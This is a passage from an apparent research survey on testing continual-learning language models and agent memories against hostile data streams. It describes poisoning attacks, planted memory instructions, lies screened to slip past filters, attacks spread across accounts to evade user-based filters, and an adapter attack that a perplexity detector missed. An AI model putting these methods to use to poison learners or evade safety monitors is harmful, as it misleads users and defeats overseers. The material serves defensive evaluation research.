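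Ju and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study repeated learning cycles, in which errors might build up or the model might correct itself. SafetyMix trains a classifier once on a fixed set of messages. It has a good method for mixing honest and hostile users, but its facts never change and the order of its messages does not matter.

### Streaming facts that change

The changing facts come from OAKS, a benchmark that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) present in *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* The model reads a long text in chunks of about 2,000 tokens and answers the same questions after every chunk. Each question has a correct answer for each point in the text. In *Around the World in Eighty Days*, for instance, one question is how Phileas Fogg is travelling. The answer is an elephant after chunks 10 to 13, a train after 14 and 15, and the steamer *Rangoon* after 16 to 19. A model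 that answered "elephant" from chunk 10 to chunk 15 and correctly afterwards would get eight of the ten answers right and score 80% for that stretch.

One of the two datasets has an average of 87 simple facts about people, places and objects hidden in the text of novels, and 1,224 questions about those facts. The other has 870 multiple-choice questions about 39 complete novels. A model drafted these questions, and people familiar with the books then checked the answers at every interval and discarded or replaced many of the drafts. In both datasets, the correct answer to a question changes 4.7 times on average.

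Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on the hidden facts, at 66.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the novels, at 76.7%. Newer models may do better. Average accuracy on the hidden facts fell from 42.2% for questions with two or three changes to 33.3% for those with six or more. With Qwen2.5-7B as the underlying model, three memory systems scored between 20.8% and 31.3%, below the 32.4% scored by a simple search over earlier chunks.

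Models with similar overall accuracy can fail in different ways. Kim and colleagues divide wrong answers into those given before a model first catches up with a change, those given after it has caught up and lost track again, and those from periods in which it never catches up. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS 120B had almost the same accuracy on the hidden facts, 37.8% and 37.5%. But Gemma missed whole periods twice as often (30.3% of all its answers, against 15.1% for GPT-OSS), while GPT-OSS more often lost an answer it had already found (38.8%, against 26.5% for Gemma). GPT-OSS might therefore be easier to mislead, but OAKS contains no planted false updates to test this.

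Models were also unstable without any attack. While a fact stayed the same, an average of 32.1% of answers across a sample of models were new and wrong. A tester who adds false updates to such a stream has to know this background rate before attributing a wrong answer to an attack.

OAKS tests systems that keep earlier text or notes, and leaves changes to the weights for later work. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2023) had already tested weight changes with a similar setup in *Online Continual Knowledge Learning for Language Models*. They trained T5, an older language model, on a stream of dated facts, showing it each item once, and tested it with a parallel stream of questions. Like the OAKS stream, theirs contained no hostile items.

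### Mixing true and false updates

A tester can turn a stream of changing facts into a hostile one by adding reports of changes that never happened. Suppose the town library closes at six. Item 180 in the stream correctly announces a change to eight, item 450 falsely says five, and item 750 correctly announces a change to seven. The tester probes a copy of the learner after every 100 items:

| Items read | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
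|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True closing time | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Learner's answer | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The learner answers seven of the ten probes correctly. After 200 items its answer is out of date, and after 500 and 600 it repeats the false report. OAKS would count those two answers as lost track, so a hostile stream needs a separate score for answers that match the planted value. The planted value should also be one that the fact never truly has, or the tester could not tell an outdated answer from a successful attack. A system that learned nothing would answer "six" throughout, so it would never repeat the false report but would be right only once.

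True and false updates in the stream should look alike. Metales and Grabenheinrich did this with CounterFact, a public collection of real facts paired with false alternatives. They presented some alternatives as lies and another 100 as genuine changes, each backed by a trusted source. They then tested a filter that held back claims that strongly contradicted what the original model had learned. It held back 77% of the lies and 75% of the genuine changes, so it was detecting contradiction rather than falsehood.

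Adding this filter to a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time reduced the share of these lies that the model accepted from 18% to 7%, but it also reduced the share of genuine changes that the model learned from 90% to 24%. A stream without genuine changes would have shown only the drop in accepted lies.

If nothing separates true updates from false ones, however, no learner can do well. Hossain and colleagues prove a version of this for rules that use only two cues, the channel a claim came through and the time since anything last confirmed the old belief. Let a be the rate at which such a rule accepts planted claims and r the rate at which it rejects genuine changes. Against the attacker who imitates genuine changes best,

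a + r ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ measures how different the planted claims still look on those two cues, from 0 for identical to 1 for fully distinguishable. If δ is 0.2, a rule that accepts only 10% of planted claims must reject at least 70% of genuine changes. The stream therefore has to contain further evidence that a competent learner could use, such as a later confirmation, a reliable source, or a user who answers when the system asks whether a preference has really changed.

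The evidence should not be perfectly reliable either, or the test will reward a learner for trusting a single cue. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) uses 60 scenarios in which facts change and some statements are false. In four of the five groups, the confident statements were true, and a memory that gave them more weight was right every time. Singh added the fifth group to guard against a rigged test. There, the true statements were hesitant and the false ones confident, and the same memory was wrong every time.

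The stream also needs planted and outdated sources, because a test with only perfect sources would not reveal the weaknesses they expose. Metales and Grabenheinrich let the learner accept a held-back claim if a trusted source agreed with it. With sources for half of the claims, the learner took in 23 lies per 1,000 learned claims, compared with 41 when it used the judge alone. After an attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the lies about known facts, the figure rose to 65. When 30% of the sources for genuine changes were out of date instead, the learner took in no extra lies, but the share of genuine changes it learned fell from 63% to 48%.

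### Harmless twins

A harmless twin matches an adversarial item in topic, length, format and source, and differs only in the unwanted content. The tester can run the stream once with the adversarial items and once with their twins in the same positions. Any item can push older notes out of a memory, shift a model's style or trigger another update. Because these side effects occur in both runs, a difference in the answers is more likely to come from the unwanted content.

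*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of pairing to study how agents turn experiences into memories. In one condition, fabricated records replace part of an authentic history, and the total length stays the same. Two reviewers checked all 1,016 pairs in the benchmark and sent 48 back for repair. The researchers did not choose or refine cases based on whether an attack succeeded, which would have exaggerated the models' vulnerability. With the clean histories, all six models gave wrong answers less than 4% of the time, so forming a memory did little harm by itself.

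Twins are easier to write if the tester decides what an item means before choosing its wording. *MemPoison* starts each family of cases from a correct behaviour and a poisoned one for the same task, then varies only the wording. A tester can extend this method by adding a harmless item to each family and rewording it as often as the hostile one, so that the results depend less on a single phrase. Labelling each attack family also lets the tester withhold whole families later.

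Evaluators can also put twins in the same stream as the adversarial items, to detect filters that block anything on a sensitive topic and learners that change too readily. Hossain and colleagues' benchmark includes conversations that contain only harmless noise, which partly serve this purpose. A defence that judged claims by their channel still recorded 19.6% of these false signals as preferences, and the CAPTURE system recorded 8.9%. The benchmark contains nearly all the ingredients of such a stream, but it puts real changes, noise and attacks in separate groups of conversations, while a deployed learner receives them together.

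### Choosing the adversarial share

Published streams differ greatly in how much of their content is hostile. In most SafetyMix experiments, half of the users are trolls. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) plants only one instruction in a long sequence of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. In 31 of its 155 sequences, the agent's memory first receives a history averaging 48 harmless conversations, or about 500 messages. This tests whether the planted instruction survives in a memory that already holds a lot.

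The tester should keep the legitimate material constant when changing the share of adversarial data. Metales and Grabenheinrich use the same 400 new facts at every setting and add 171 lies for a share of 30%, or 400 for 50%. If the stream's length stayed fixed instead, each added lie would replace a true item, and the learner might do worse because it had less to learn from. SafetyMix shows this effect in its experiment with perfect removal, where error doubled from 4% to 8% even though no mislabelled messages remained.

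The report should also state which total the share of lies is measured against. In the experiments with 100 genuine changes, the 171 lies are 30% of the new facts and lies combined, but about 25% of all 671 claims. A tester should try several values of both the share and the number of lies.

### Order and bursts

The order of the data alone can change what a system learns. Pan and colleagues gave agents the same authentic experiences and used the same procedure to combine them into a memory, varying only the sequence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept its correct behaviour in 77.5% of cases with random orders, but in only 42.1% with an order designed to mislead it. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 83.5% to 62.4%.

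No single item in those sequences was false, so a filter that inspects items one at a time would have nothing to remove. It is unclear whether an outside attacker could impose such an order, and Pan and colleagues do not claim to measure how likely this is. The result mainly gives testers another reason to run each stream in several random orders, and to treat a designed order as a separate attack. The shuffling has to keep successive changes in sequence, so that the announcement of the library's second change never comes before the first. Tasks can also depend on each other, for instance if one deletes a file that another needs, and Yang and colleagues check each sequence for such conflicts.

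A burst is a run of hostile items that arrive close together. Shuffling makes long bursts unlikely, so the tester has to build them on purpose. Bursts matter most for systems that update in batches. Metales and Grabenheinrich's learner processes 16 claims at a time, and one of its defences undoes an update if the model's answers to unrelated questions get worse. In their shuffled stream, this hardly changed the share of lies among the learned claims, because undoing a batch also discarded the true claims in it. If all 16 claims were lies, undoing the batch would lose nothing useful. But it is doubtful that the defence would detect the attack, since a lie about one fact barely affects answers about others.

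### Repetition and coordinated accounts

Singh simulated a memory that had received four trustworthy statements of a fact and then a number of false ones. A memory that kept the latest statement failed after a single false one. A memory that went with the majority withstood three false statements but always failed after ten. A memory that limited how much it trusted each channel withstood 50, though the simulation assumed that each channel's trustworthiness was known. But with this limit, accuracy in the scenarios with changing facts fell from 100% to 54% when true corrections arrived through a channel with a low trust rating.

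True items should repeat about as often as false ones. Otherwise a learner could score well by treating anything it has seen often as false, and would then fail on real news that many people report. The repeated items should also vary in wording, because exact copies are easy to detect.

Repetition may help a model learn legitimate facts, but the evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues' model answered 21.4% of questions exactly right after a stream with redundant facts and 15.1% after one in which each fact appeared once. But the redundant stream also had a far larger share of facts that never change (37.6% against 0.03%), so the higher score may not be due to repetition. A better test would use one stream and vary only the number of times facts are repeated.

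When several accounts send the same claim, the tester has to decide how to divide the hostile messages between them. Suppose an attacker has 100 hostile messages. If ten accounts send ten each and nothing else, a filter that removes users with more than 30% suspicious messages could catch all of them. If 100 accounts each send one hostile message and nine ordinary ones, only 10% of each account's messages are hostile, and the same filter removes none of the accounts. Users in SafetyMix act independently, so its results do not show how well the user-based filters would withstand this kind of coordination.

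Agreement between accounts is also evidence that a claim is true, as long as the accounts are independent. Metales and Grabenheinrich propose that a learner should count independent chains of reporting, because copies of one report add no evidence. They have not tested the idea. A stream could test it by including both a false claim that one attacker sends from 20 accounts and a true event that 20 residents report separately. The residents would describe different details at different times, which the learner could use to tell their reports from the attacker's copies.

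### Fixed and responsive streams

A static attacker produces a fixed stream, so two learners receive exactly the same items. A dynamic attacker adapts the stream to the learner's responses, which is closer to a real attack but makes the stream differ between runs and between learners.

Some attacks fall between these two designs because the attacker adapts before the run and then leaves the items unchanged. In Metales and Grabenheinrich's experiments, an attacker with access to the original model could screen lies and submit only those that did not strongly contradict the model. Only 23% of lies about known facts passed the screening, but those that did were 4.4 times as likely to get through the learner's defences. With one judge, the rate rose from 2.6% to 11.5%. Yang and colleagues had a model revise the planted instruction over several rounds on separate practice tasks, then used the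 revised instruction in the benchmark. This raised attack success by between about 2% and 31%, depending on the memory system.

An adaptive attacker can change which defence looks best. In Hossain and colleagues' fixed attacks, 11.5% of attacks succeeded against the CAPTURE system, compared with 20.0% against a simpler filter that judged claims by their channel. When the attacker had CAPTURE's weights and adapted to it, 24.7% succeeded, and the filter was slightly more secure than CAPTURE, though it still followed fewer genuine changes.

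A fixed stream is better for comparing versions of a learner or repeating another laboratory's result, while a responsive stream is better for looking for weaknesses that the fixed one missed. In a responsive run, the tester has to set limits on the attacker's accounts, messages and trial queries, and repeat the run several times to see how much the outcome varies. Saving every message from a responsive run produces a new fixed stream, but the saved attack is tailored to the learner it was used against. A second learner may withstand the replay and still fail against an attacker who adapts to that learner.

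## Comparing the learning model with a frozen copy

Suppose a learning model receives a stream of 1,000 items, including several hostile ones claiming that the tap water is unsafe, and then gives a resident the same answer. The stream may not be the cause, because the rumour may have been in the model's original training data, the wording of the question may have suggested the answer, or the model may give that answer once in ten tries by chance. Outsiders could not rule out such explanations for Tay's worst tweets, because they had no copy of Tay that had received the same messages without learning from them.

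In a paired test, the tester gives the same stream and the same probes to two copies of the released system, one with learning switched on (the online run) and one with it switched off (the frozen run). For example, if the stream contains 40 false claims and the online copy asserts 15 of them while the frozen copy asserts 11, incorporation is 37.5% − 27.5% = 10 percentage points, or four claims. Without the frozen run, the tester might have attributed all 15 to the stream.

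The tester can also compare the two runs claim by claim. Suppose the online learner makes six claims that the frozen copy does not, and omits two that the frozen copy makes. Some of these eight differences may be due to chance, because models usually choose their words partly at random. A second frozen run with a different random seed shows how many answers change when the model has learned nothing. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of agents in a simulated grid world, measures this random variation by replaying every saved version of an agent three more times with fixed weights and new random seeds.

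Everything except learning should be the same in both runs, including the developer's instructions, the limits on reply length and the sampling settings. If a provider hosts the model, the tester should do both runs in the same period, since the provider may change the model from week to week. A paired test is simplest with a fixed stream.

### Probing a copy of the learner

The learner may learn from a probe, since a probe is also a message. Forty probes after every 100 items would add 400 messages to a stream of 1,000 items, all of them about the planted claims. The tester should therefore save a *snapshot* of the learner's state, load it into a copy, probe the copy and delete it. The original then continues with the stream, unaffected by the probes.

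*SEAGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that revise their own instructions and tools, saves a frozen copy of the agent before it has learned anything and again at intervals. At the end, it runs the first and last copies on the same held-out tasks. *ManimAgent* (2026) uses the same method for an agent that makes teaching material, with snapshots when the agent's memory holds 0, 50, 100 and 200 entries. Its main result comes from testing these snapshots on a fixed set of tasks, because scores collected along the stream also depend on which tasks come early or late.

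Freezing a memory for a probe means the system can still read its notes but cannot write new ones. *EvoDisco* (2026) keeps retrieval on and disables writing during its final evaluation. If the tester switched off the whole memory, the probes would measure a different system. Some memories also change without a new note, for example by ranking notes by how often the system has used them. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) therefore allows its evaluation logs to count uses but forbids the system to use those counts for retrieval.

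A tester can check that the freeze worked by computing a hash of the files before and after the probes and comparing the two. A hash is a short code that changes if any of the files changes. *Externalise the Memory* (2026), a study of agents in simulated environments, uses such a check to confirm that nothing wrote to the agents' memory during the test.

Snapshots are harder with a commercial assistant because customers cannot copy its state. The tester can instead use a separate account for each set of probes, give each account the stream up to the chosen point, probe it once and abandon it. Probing after every 100 items of a 1,000-item stream takes ten accounts and 100 + 200 + … + 1,000 = 5,500 stream messages. This method is less exact than copying the state, because two accounts that receive the same messages may save different notes.

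### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) makes the most thorough use of paired runs on honest data. It tested language models on 301 problems in six sequences. The models fixed bugs in two code repositories, mapped radio transmitters, estimated patients' survival, answered questions about a database, played poker and forecast furniture sales.

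A sequence had to meet three conditions to enter the benchmark. It needed headroom, meaning that all systems start well below the maximum score because they lack facts specific to that sequence. Its problems had to share a hidden structure, such as an opponent's habits, that a system could discover and reuse. The environment also had to give feedback, such as error messages or test results, that could help the system learn that structure. Two of the researchers reviewed each sequence. Two or three experts in the field then judged whether it was realistic, whether its knowledge was reusable and whether performance should measurably improve.

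These conditions rule out simply stringing together questions from existing benchmarks. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa gave the example of a mathematics exam, where solving the first problem helps little with the second. Even a system that learned perfectly would show no improvement on such a sequence.

In the database sequence, a system answers 40 questions about product reviews in a database with obscure column names and inconsistent units. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, so answering correctly after three queries scores 0.8. A wrong answer scores 0. A system that remembers where the prices are needs fewer queries next time. After question 20 the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes false.

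Each system answers the questions in sequence, keeping its state throughout, and also answers each question from a fresh start. The *gain* on a question is the reward with state minus the reward without it. Question difficulty and model strength each move both rewards in the same direction, so the difference reflects what the system has carried over.

Rewards have different scales in different sequences, so Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

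normalised gain = (average reward with state − average reward without state) / (maximum reward − average reward without state).

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 0.551 on the database questions with its state and 0.205 without it. Its normalised gain was (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205), or about 44% of the possible improvement. Normalised reward uses a similar formula, but measures every system against the same baseline, GPT-5.4 without state.

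The table shows seven of the twelve combinations of system and model. "Plain context" keeps the whole record of earlier problems in the model's context. The notepad system has the model maintain its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the most relevant ones, and ACE updates a written playbook after each problem.

| System | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
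|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.8 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. This is clear for reward but less so for gain, because Mem0 and plain context had equal gain when used with GPT-5.4. The figures differ slightly on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* in late November 2026, where Mem0 was ahead on gain (22.4% against 18.9%) and still behind on reward (14.8% against 18.9%).

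The result does not hold for every memory system either. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, tested a memory that stores a general rule only after later experience supports it. It had the highest overall score on the same six sequences with each of four models, ahead of plain context, Mem0 and ACE. The sequences are also short, with 12 to 120 problems each. Asawa said in the talk that it is unknown whether plain context would do worse over hundreds or thousands of problems.

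Gain can also be misleading when reported without reward. On the survival estimates, the notepad system with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain of all twelve combinations and the lowest reward. Its estimates without state were so poor that it improved a great deal and still did worse than predicting the same average for every group of patients.

Learning made some systems worse even when the data was honest. The same notepad system won about 115 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 poker hands, compared with 317 when it started each hand fresh. So if performance falls after a hostile stream, the tester should check the online run that used harmless counterparts of the hostile data before blaming the attacker.

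Asawa and colleagues averaged most results with state over five runs but ran each baseline without state only once, because the order of the problems cannot affect it. The baseline's score can still vary by chance, and their margins of error for gain leave out this variation. *Learning on the Job* shows why repeating the baseline is useful. An agent without memory cannot improve from one trial to the next, so any change in its score is noise.

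Huang and Ma made a finer comparison to find which entries in a memory do harm. They froze the memory, removed one entry at a time, and measured how much the score on later tasks changed. Between 12% and 33% of entries had lowered the score, depending on the memory system and the sequence. A tester could use this method to trace an unwanted answer to the entry behind it. It would miss a false claim that the memory holds twice, because removing either copy leaves the other.

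Continual Learning Bench contains no attacks, and none of the systems tested on it updates its weights. A test of adversarial learning can still use its method for measuring utility gain and its conditions for building the legitimate part of a stream.

### What "frozen" leaves switched on

Asawa and colleagues' baseline has no access to earlier history. In other studies, a "frozen" model has fixed weights but can still read what came before. The choice between these baselines can change the result more than the choice of learning method.

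*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares StepLearn, a system that learns rules from experience, with two baselines: GPT-5-mini without any history and GPT-5-mini with its past interactions in the context. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, agents had five attempts at each task. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 21.6% of attempts without history and 40.8% with it. StepLearn reached 84.0%, which is 62 points above the first baseline and 43 above the second. On a set of website tasks, history made almost no difference (46.5% without it and 45.8% with it), and StepLearn reached 59.9%.

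Comparing a system with the baseline without history measures the effect of everything the system carries forward. A system that learns through its context or its notes needs this baseline, because a "frozen" run that kept them would still be learning. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests agents in unfamiliar games, uses such a baseline, which keeps the dialogue during an episode and discards it before the next.

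A frozen copy that sees the same conversation history is the right baseline for measuring what weight updates add. A chatbot can read the earlier part of a conversation, so a hostile conversation can mislead it without changing any weights. If the frozen copy cannot see that conversation, the measured effect of the weight updates will also include the effect of reading it.

If a system stores what it learns in both weights and notes, the tester can switch each off separately. *Externalise the Memory* compares an agent with and without access to stored lessons while keeping the adapter the same, so only the lessons can explain a difference. In another comparison, the adapter changes too, so either the adapter or the lessons could explain a difference.

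A provider deciding whether to turn on learning needs a third kind of baseline, the system it would otherwise release. If that system is an ordinary chatbot with saved memories, the frozen copy should have saved memories too.

### An adapter that learns from an attacker's messages

*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) applies the baseline with history to hostile data. It examines a chat system that trains an adapter on each user message and discards the adapter when the conversation ends. The system answers each message first, then takes a training step that makes the message's wording more predictable to the model. It never trains on its own replies. The attacker is an ordinary user who cannot see the adapter or the settings and wants the model to comply with a harmful request at the end of the conversation.

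Feng and colleagues used 100 streams, one for each of 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Each stream had 12 messages, all fixed in advance. In the online run, the adapter learned from the first 11 messages and the model then answered the twelfth. In the frozen run, the model received the same messages and kept the conversation in its context, but the adapter stayed empty.

Another model scored each final reply from 1 to 10 for how fully it met the harmful request, and a score of 7 or more counted as a success. The researchers first scored one reply from the tested model, generated by always choosing the most likely next token. They then sampled ten replies at random and counted the attack as successful if at least one reply succeeded. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for four open models.

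| Model | One reply, frozen | One reply, online | Ten replies, frozen | Ten replies, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |
| Average | 34.25% | 47.25% | 43.75% | 66% |

Learning raised the average ASR by 13.00 percentage points with one reply and by 22.25 with ten. With one reply, the frozen models complied in 34.25% of cases, so most of the successes would have happened without learning. Running only the online models would have given an ASR of 47.25%, with no way to tell how much of it was due to learning.

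The share of individual random replies that succeeded rose by about 13.5 points on average, almost the same as in the test with one reply, so the larger rise with ten replies does not mean that the model had learned more. Counting the best of ten magnifies small risks. If each reply has a 5% chance of being harmful, at least one of ten will be harmful about 40% of the time, and at 10% the figure is about 65%. An attacker who can regenerate replies benefits from this, so both the single-reply and best-of-ten rates are worth reporting.

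### Did the attacker's text cause the rise?

Training might weaken a model's refusals regardless of the text it trains on. To test this, Feng and colleagues still had the model answer the attacker's messages, but after each one they trained the adapter on a replacement text that never appeared in the conversation. The replacements were harmless questions on the same topic, harmful messages about a different topic, and harmless instructions on unrelated subjects.

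Replacing the attacker's messages with any of the three other kinds of training data removed most of the rise in ASR. With ten replies, the average ASR was 43.5% after training on either harmless questions about the same topic or unrelated instructions, practically the same as in the frozen run. After harmful messages about another topic it was 48.25%, far below the 66% that the attacker's own messages produced. Individual models differed from their frozen runs by up to 11 points in either direction, but neither the topic nor harmful content was enough by itself to reproduce the rise.

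The harmless questions were on the same topic as the messages they replaced and about as long, so they served as a control. Testers can use this control with any model whose training data they can swap. It is harder to use with a closed service, whose operator chooses what the model learns from.

A second problem is that the conversations in the two runs diverge. Once the adapter has changed, the model gives different replies, which become part of the conversation it reads next. The difference between the runs therefore includes a direct effect of the adapter and an indirect effect through the conversation. To separate these effects, Feng and colleagues paired each Qwen3-8B conversation with each adapter and generated the final reply again. They used a slightly different training setting here, which is why one figure is 73% instead of 72%.

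| Conversation the model reads | Empty adapter, one reply | Trained adapter, one reply | Empty adapter, ten replies | Trained adapter, ten replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the frozen run | 59% | 66% | 67% | 71% |
| From the online run | 60% | 73% | 80% | 85% |
| None | 1% | 8% | 5% | 35% |

With one reply, the trained adapter alone raised the ASR by 7 points and the changed conversation alone by 1, while together they raised it by 14. With ten replies, the conversation had the larger effect, adding 13 points compared with the adapter's 4. Each point is one stream out of 100, so the exact split between the two effects is uncertain. The bottom row is the clearest evidence that the weights had changed harmfully, because the model had no conversation to mislead it in that test.

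In the same table, the figure rises from 1% for a model that saw only the final request to 73% for the online run. The conversation alone, with the model frozen, accounts for 58 of those 72 points. A tester who used the model that saw only the final request as the baseline might have wrongly attributed the whole rise to learning.

The change was also narrow. Without any preceding conversation, the trained adapter raised compliance from 1% to 8% on the request its stream had targeted. Compliance with the other 99 requests averaged only 2.1%, so a general set of safety questions would have missed most of the effect.

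Not every hostile stream had this effect. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other published kinds of attack, in which the adapter's training text contained no explicit harmful requests. With the first, learning changed the ASR for ten replies by −16 to +4 points, depending on the model. With the second, which covered 200 harmful requests, no result changed by more than 2.5 points.

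The first of these attacks nevertheless worked well on frozen models. With ten replies, it succeeded against frozen Gemma in 64% of cases, compared with 19% for the main attack. Turning learning on lowered its success rate to 48%. A stream can therefore mislead a model very effectively without teaching it anything, so an evaluator who ranked attacks by ASR alone would choose the wrong ones for testing incorporation.

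Feng and colleagues tested only small models, one family of training rules and 12-message conversations, so their results do not show how much would remain in an adapter that many users share for months. The discussion of measuring incorporation covers other studies of training during use.

### Two safeguards and why one of them failed

The researchers also tried two defences on the same streams. The first screened the text before the adapter learned from it. Qwen3Guard, a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, checked each of the first 11 messages separately. It flagged at least one message in every stream before the final request, and the first flag came at message 6.56 on average.

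A provider using this filter would have stopped all 100 attacks, though usually only after the adapter had learned from several messages. Feng and colleagues do not report how often the filter flags harmless conversations. They also did not test an attacker who knows about the filter and writes messages to get past it, so the 100% result applies only to these fixed streams.

The second defence checked the adapter itself for signs of damage, using *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The detector had a fixed list of 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer. A large and consistent fall in the perplexity of those answers during training suggests that the model has become more likely to give them. The detector divided the average fall by the spread across the 100 answers and raised an alarm if the result exceeded a threshold.

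On Qwen3-8B, the detector flagged none of the 100 attacks, including the 73 that succeeded. Earlier researchers had set its threshold for a different form of training, so Feng and colleagues set a new one using half of their attacks and 200 real, harmless conversations. The detector still missed every attack in the other half. Feng and colleagues then applied it to each training step separately. At the original threshold, this version flagged 80% of the attacks and 81% of the 400 harmless conversations, so it could not tell the two apart.

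The detector failed because each attack made the model more willing to comply with only one request, while the detector averaged across 100 requests. A detector would need to check the topics that a conversation had covered, or the provider could instead screen the text before it reaches the adapter.

### Scoring each item before learning from it

Snapshots measure the learner at chosen moments. A tester can also score it continuously by using every item in the stream first as a test and then as training data. The learner predicts the answer, the tester records whether the prediction was right, and the learner then sees the correct answer and updates. This method, called *test-then-train* or prequential scoring, needs no separate test set, and the learner cannot have memorised an item before the tester scores it.

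*Evaluating Online Continual Learning with CALM* (Kruszewski, Sorodoc and Mikolov, 2020) introduces a language benchmark built on this principle. A small model predicts the next character in a stream of text that switches without warning between English, French, Spanish, German and Czech. A second version switches between four kinds of English text. The average score doesn't show what happens at the switches, so the benchmark also measures the loss (the size of the prediction error) just after a switch and the time the model needs to return to its earlier level for that language.

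On CALM's longer multilingual stream, one large network had a slightly better average perplexity (4.86) than a network of 30 small modules (5.04), but it recovered more slowly when the language changed. Its perplexity rose to 8.58 in the ten batches after a switch and took about 19 batches to recover, while the modular network's rose only to 7.0 and recovered in about nine. CALM contains only honest text, but on a stream with attacks, the same two measures could show how far a burst of hostile items sets a learner back and how long the damage lasts.

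Zhao and colleagues use the same order inside the learner as a safeguard. StepLearn can use a new rule in the current episode, but saves it for general use only after it has correctly predicted outcomes in later episodes. The system locks in each prediction before the agent acts, and does not count episodes that produced or refined the rule as evidence for it.

Test-then-train scoring has a serious flaw when neighbouring items resemble each other. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, using a stream of landmark photographs in the order they were uploaded. Their "blind" classifier never looked at a photograph and only repeated the previous correct label. It was right 50% of the time because photographs of the same landmark often came one after another. Random guessing among the 10,788 possible landmarks would have scored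 about 0.01%.

Real learning models can do the same. Hammoud and colleagues trained one only on the most recent landmark photographs, and it reached 82% accuracy on the next ones. At the end of the stream, it recognised only 5% of the landmarks in a test covering the whole period. A model trained on a random sample of everything it had seen scored 34% on the next photographs and 42% on the final test.

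Subtracting a frozen model's score does not remove the gain from copying recent labels, because the frozen model cannot copy them. Suppose true and false reports arrive in alternating runs of ten, and the learner is told after each report whether it was true. A learner that repeats the last verdict is right 90% of the time without reading the reports. If a frozen model that reads them is right 80% of the time, the online learner shows a gain of 10 points without having learned to tell true reports from false ones.

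To fix this, Hammoud and colleagues test the learner on items slightly further ahead in the stream. They increase the distance until the blind classifier does no better than random guessing, which took 256 photographs in the landmark stream and 16,384 in a larger one. They choose the shortest distance that works because the world may change in the meantime. In a stream about a town, for example, the library might change its hours during a long gap between learning and testing, and the learner would be marked wrong for not knowing hours it had not yet been shown. Fixed probes on snapshots avoid this problem because the tester knows which answer is correct at each point.

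## Measuring how much unwanted content is absorbed

Incorporation is the difference in unwanted responses between the online and frozen runs. The result depends on the probes used, because a model can remember a false claim without asserting it, or act on a claim it never states. A tester therefore needs separate probes and a separate result for each of five levels.

Suppose the stream tells an assistant that the town library closes at five on weekdays, when it really closes at eight.

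| Level | Probe | Response that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | "What have people told you about the library's hours?" | It mentions a claim that the library closes at five |
| Assertion | "When does the library close on Tuesday?" | It says five |
| Action | "Remind me on Tuesday, half an hour before the library closes" | It sets the reminder for 4:30 |
| Spread | "When does the swimming pool close?" (the stream contains nothing false about the pool) | It gives a time that is too early |
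| Delay or trigger | The Tuesday question again after 500 unrelated items, and again with a phrase that accompanied the planted messages | It says five, after saying eight to the plain question earlier |

A recall probe shows whether the claim reached the learner's state. Its result does not belong in a total of unwanted responses, because the policy allows a learner to report accurately what people wrote.

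A test at one level can miss a problem at the next. A learner that updates its weights keeps no list of the messages it trained on, so it may answer "five" even if it cannot recall any claim about the library. An assistant may answer "eight" after checking the library's website, then set the reminder from a stored note that gives five. Questions only about the library would not detect wrong hours for the pool. If the tester asks every question immediately after the stream and in plain wording, the test will miss effects that appear only later or in response to a particular phrase.

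### From a stored note to an action

A high rate at one level does not guarantee a high rate at the next. Yang and colleagues had an agent read a planted instruction in the first task of a sequence, then checked whether each of five memory systems stored it, whether later tasks retrieved it, and whether the agent carried it out. A judge model counted an instruction as stored if the memory kept it whole, reworded or in part. These are the results for GPT-5.6-Luna on sequences within one domain, such as banking.

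| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Carried out when retrieved | Carried out, all later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |

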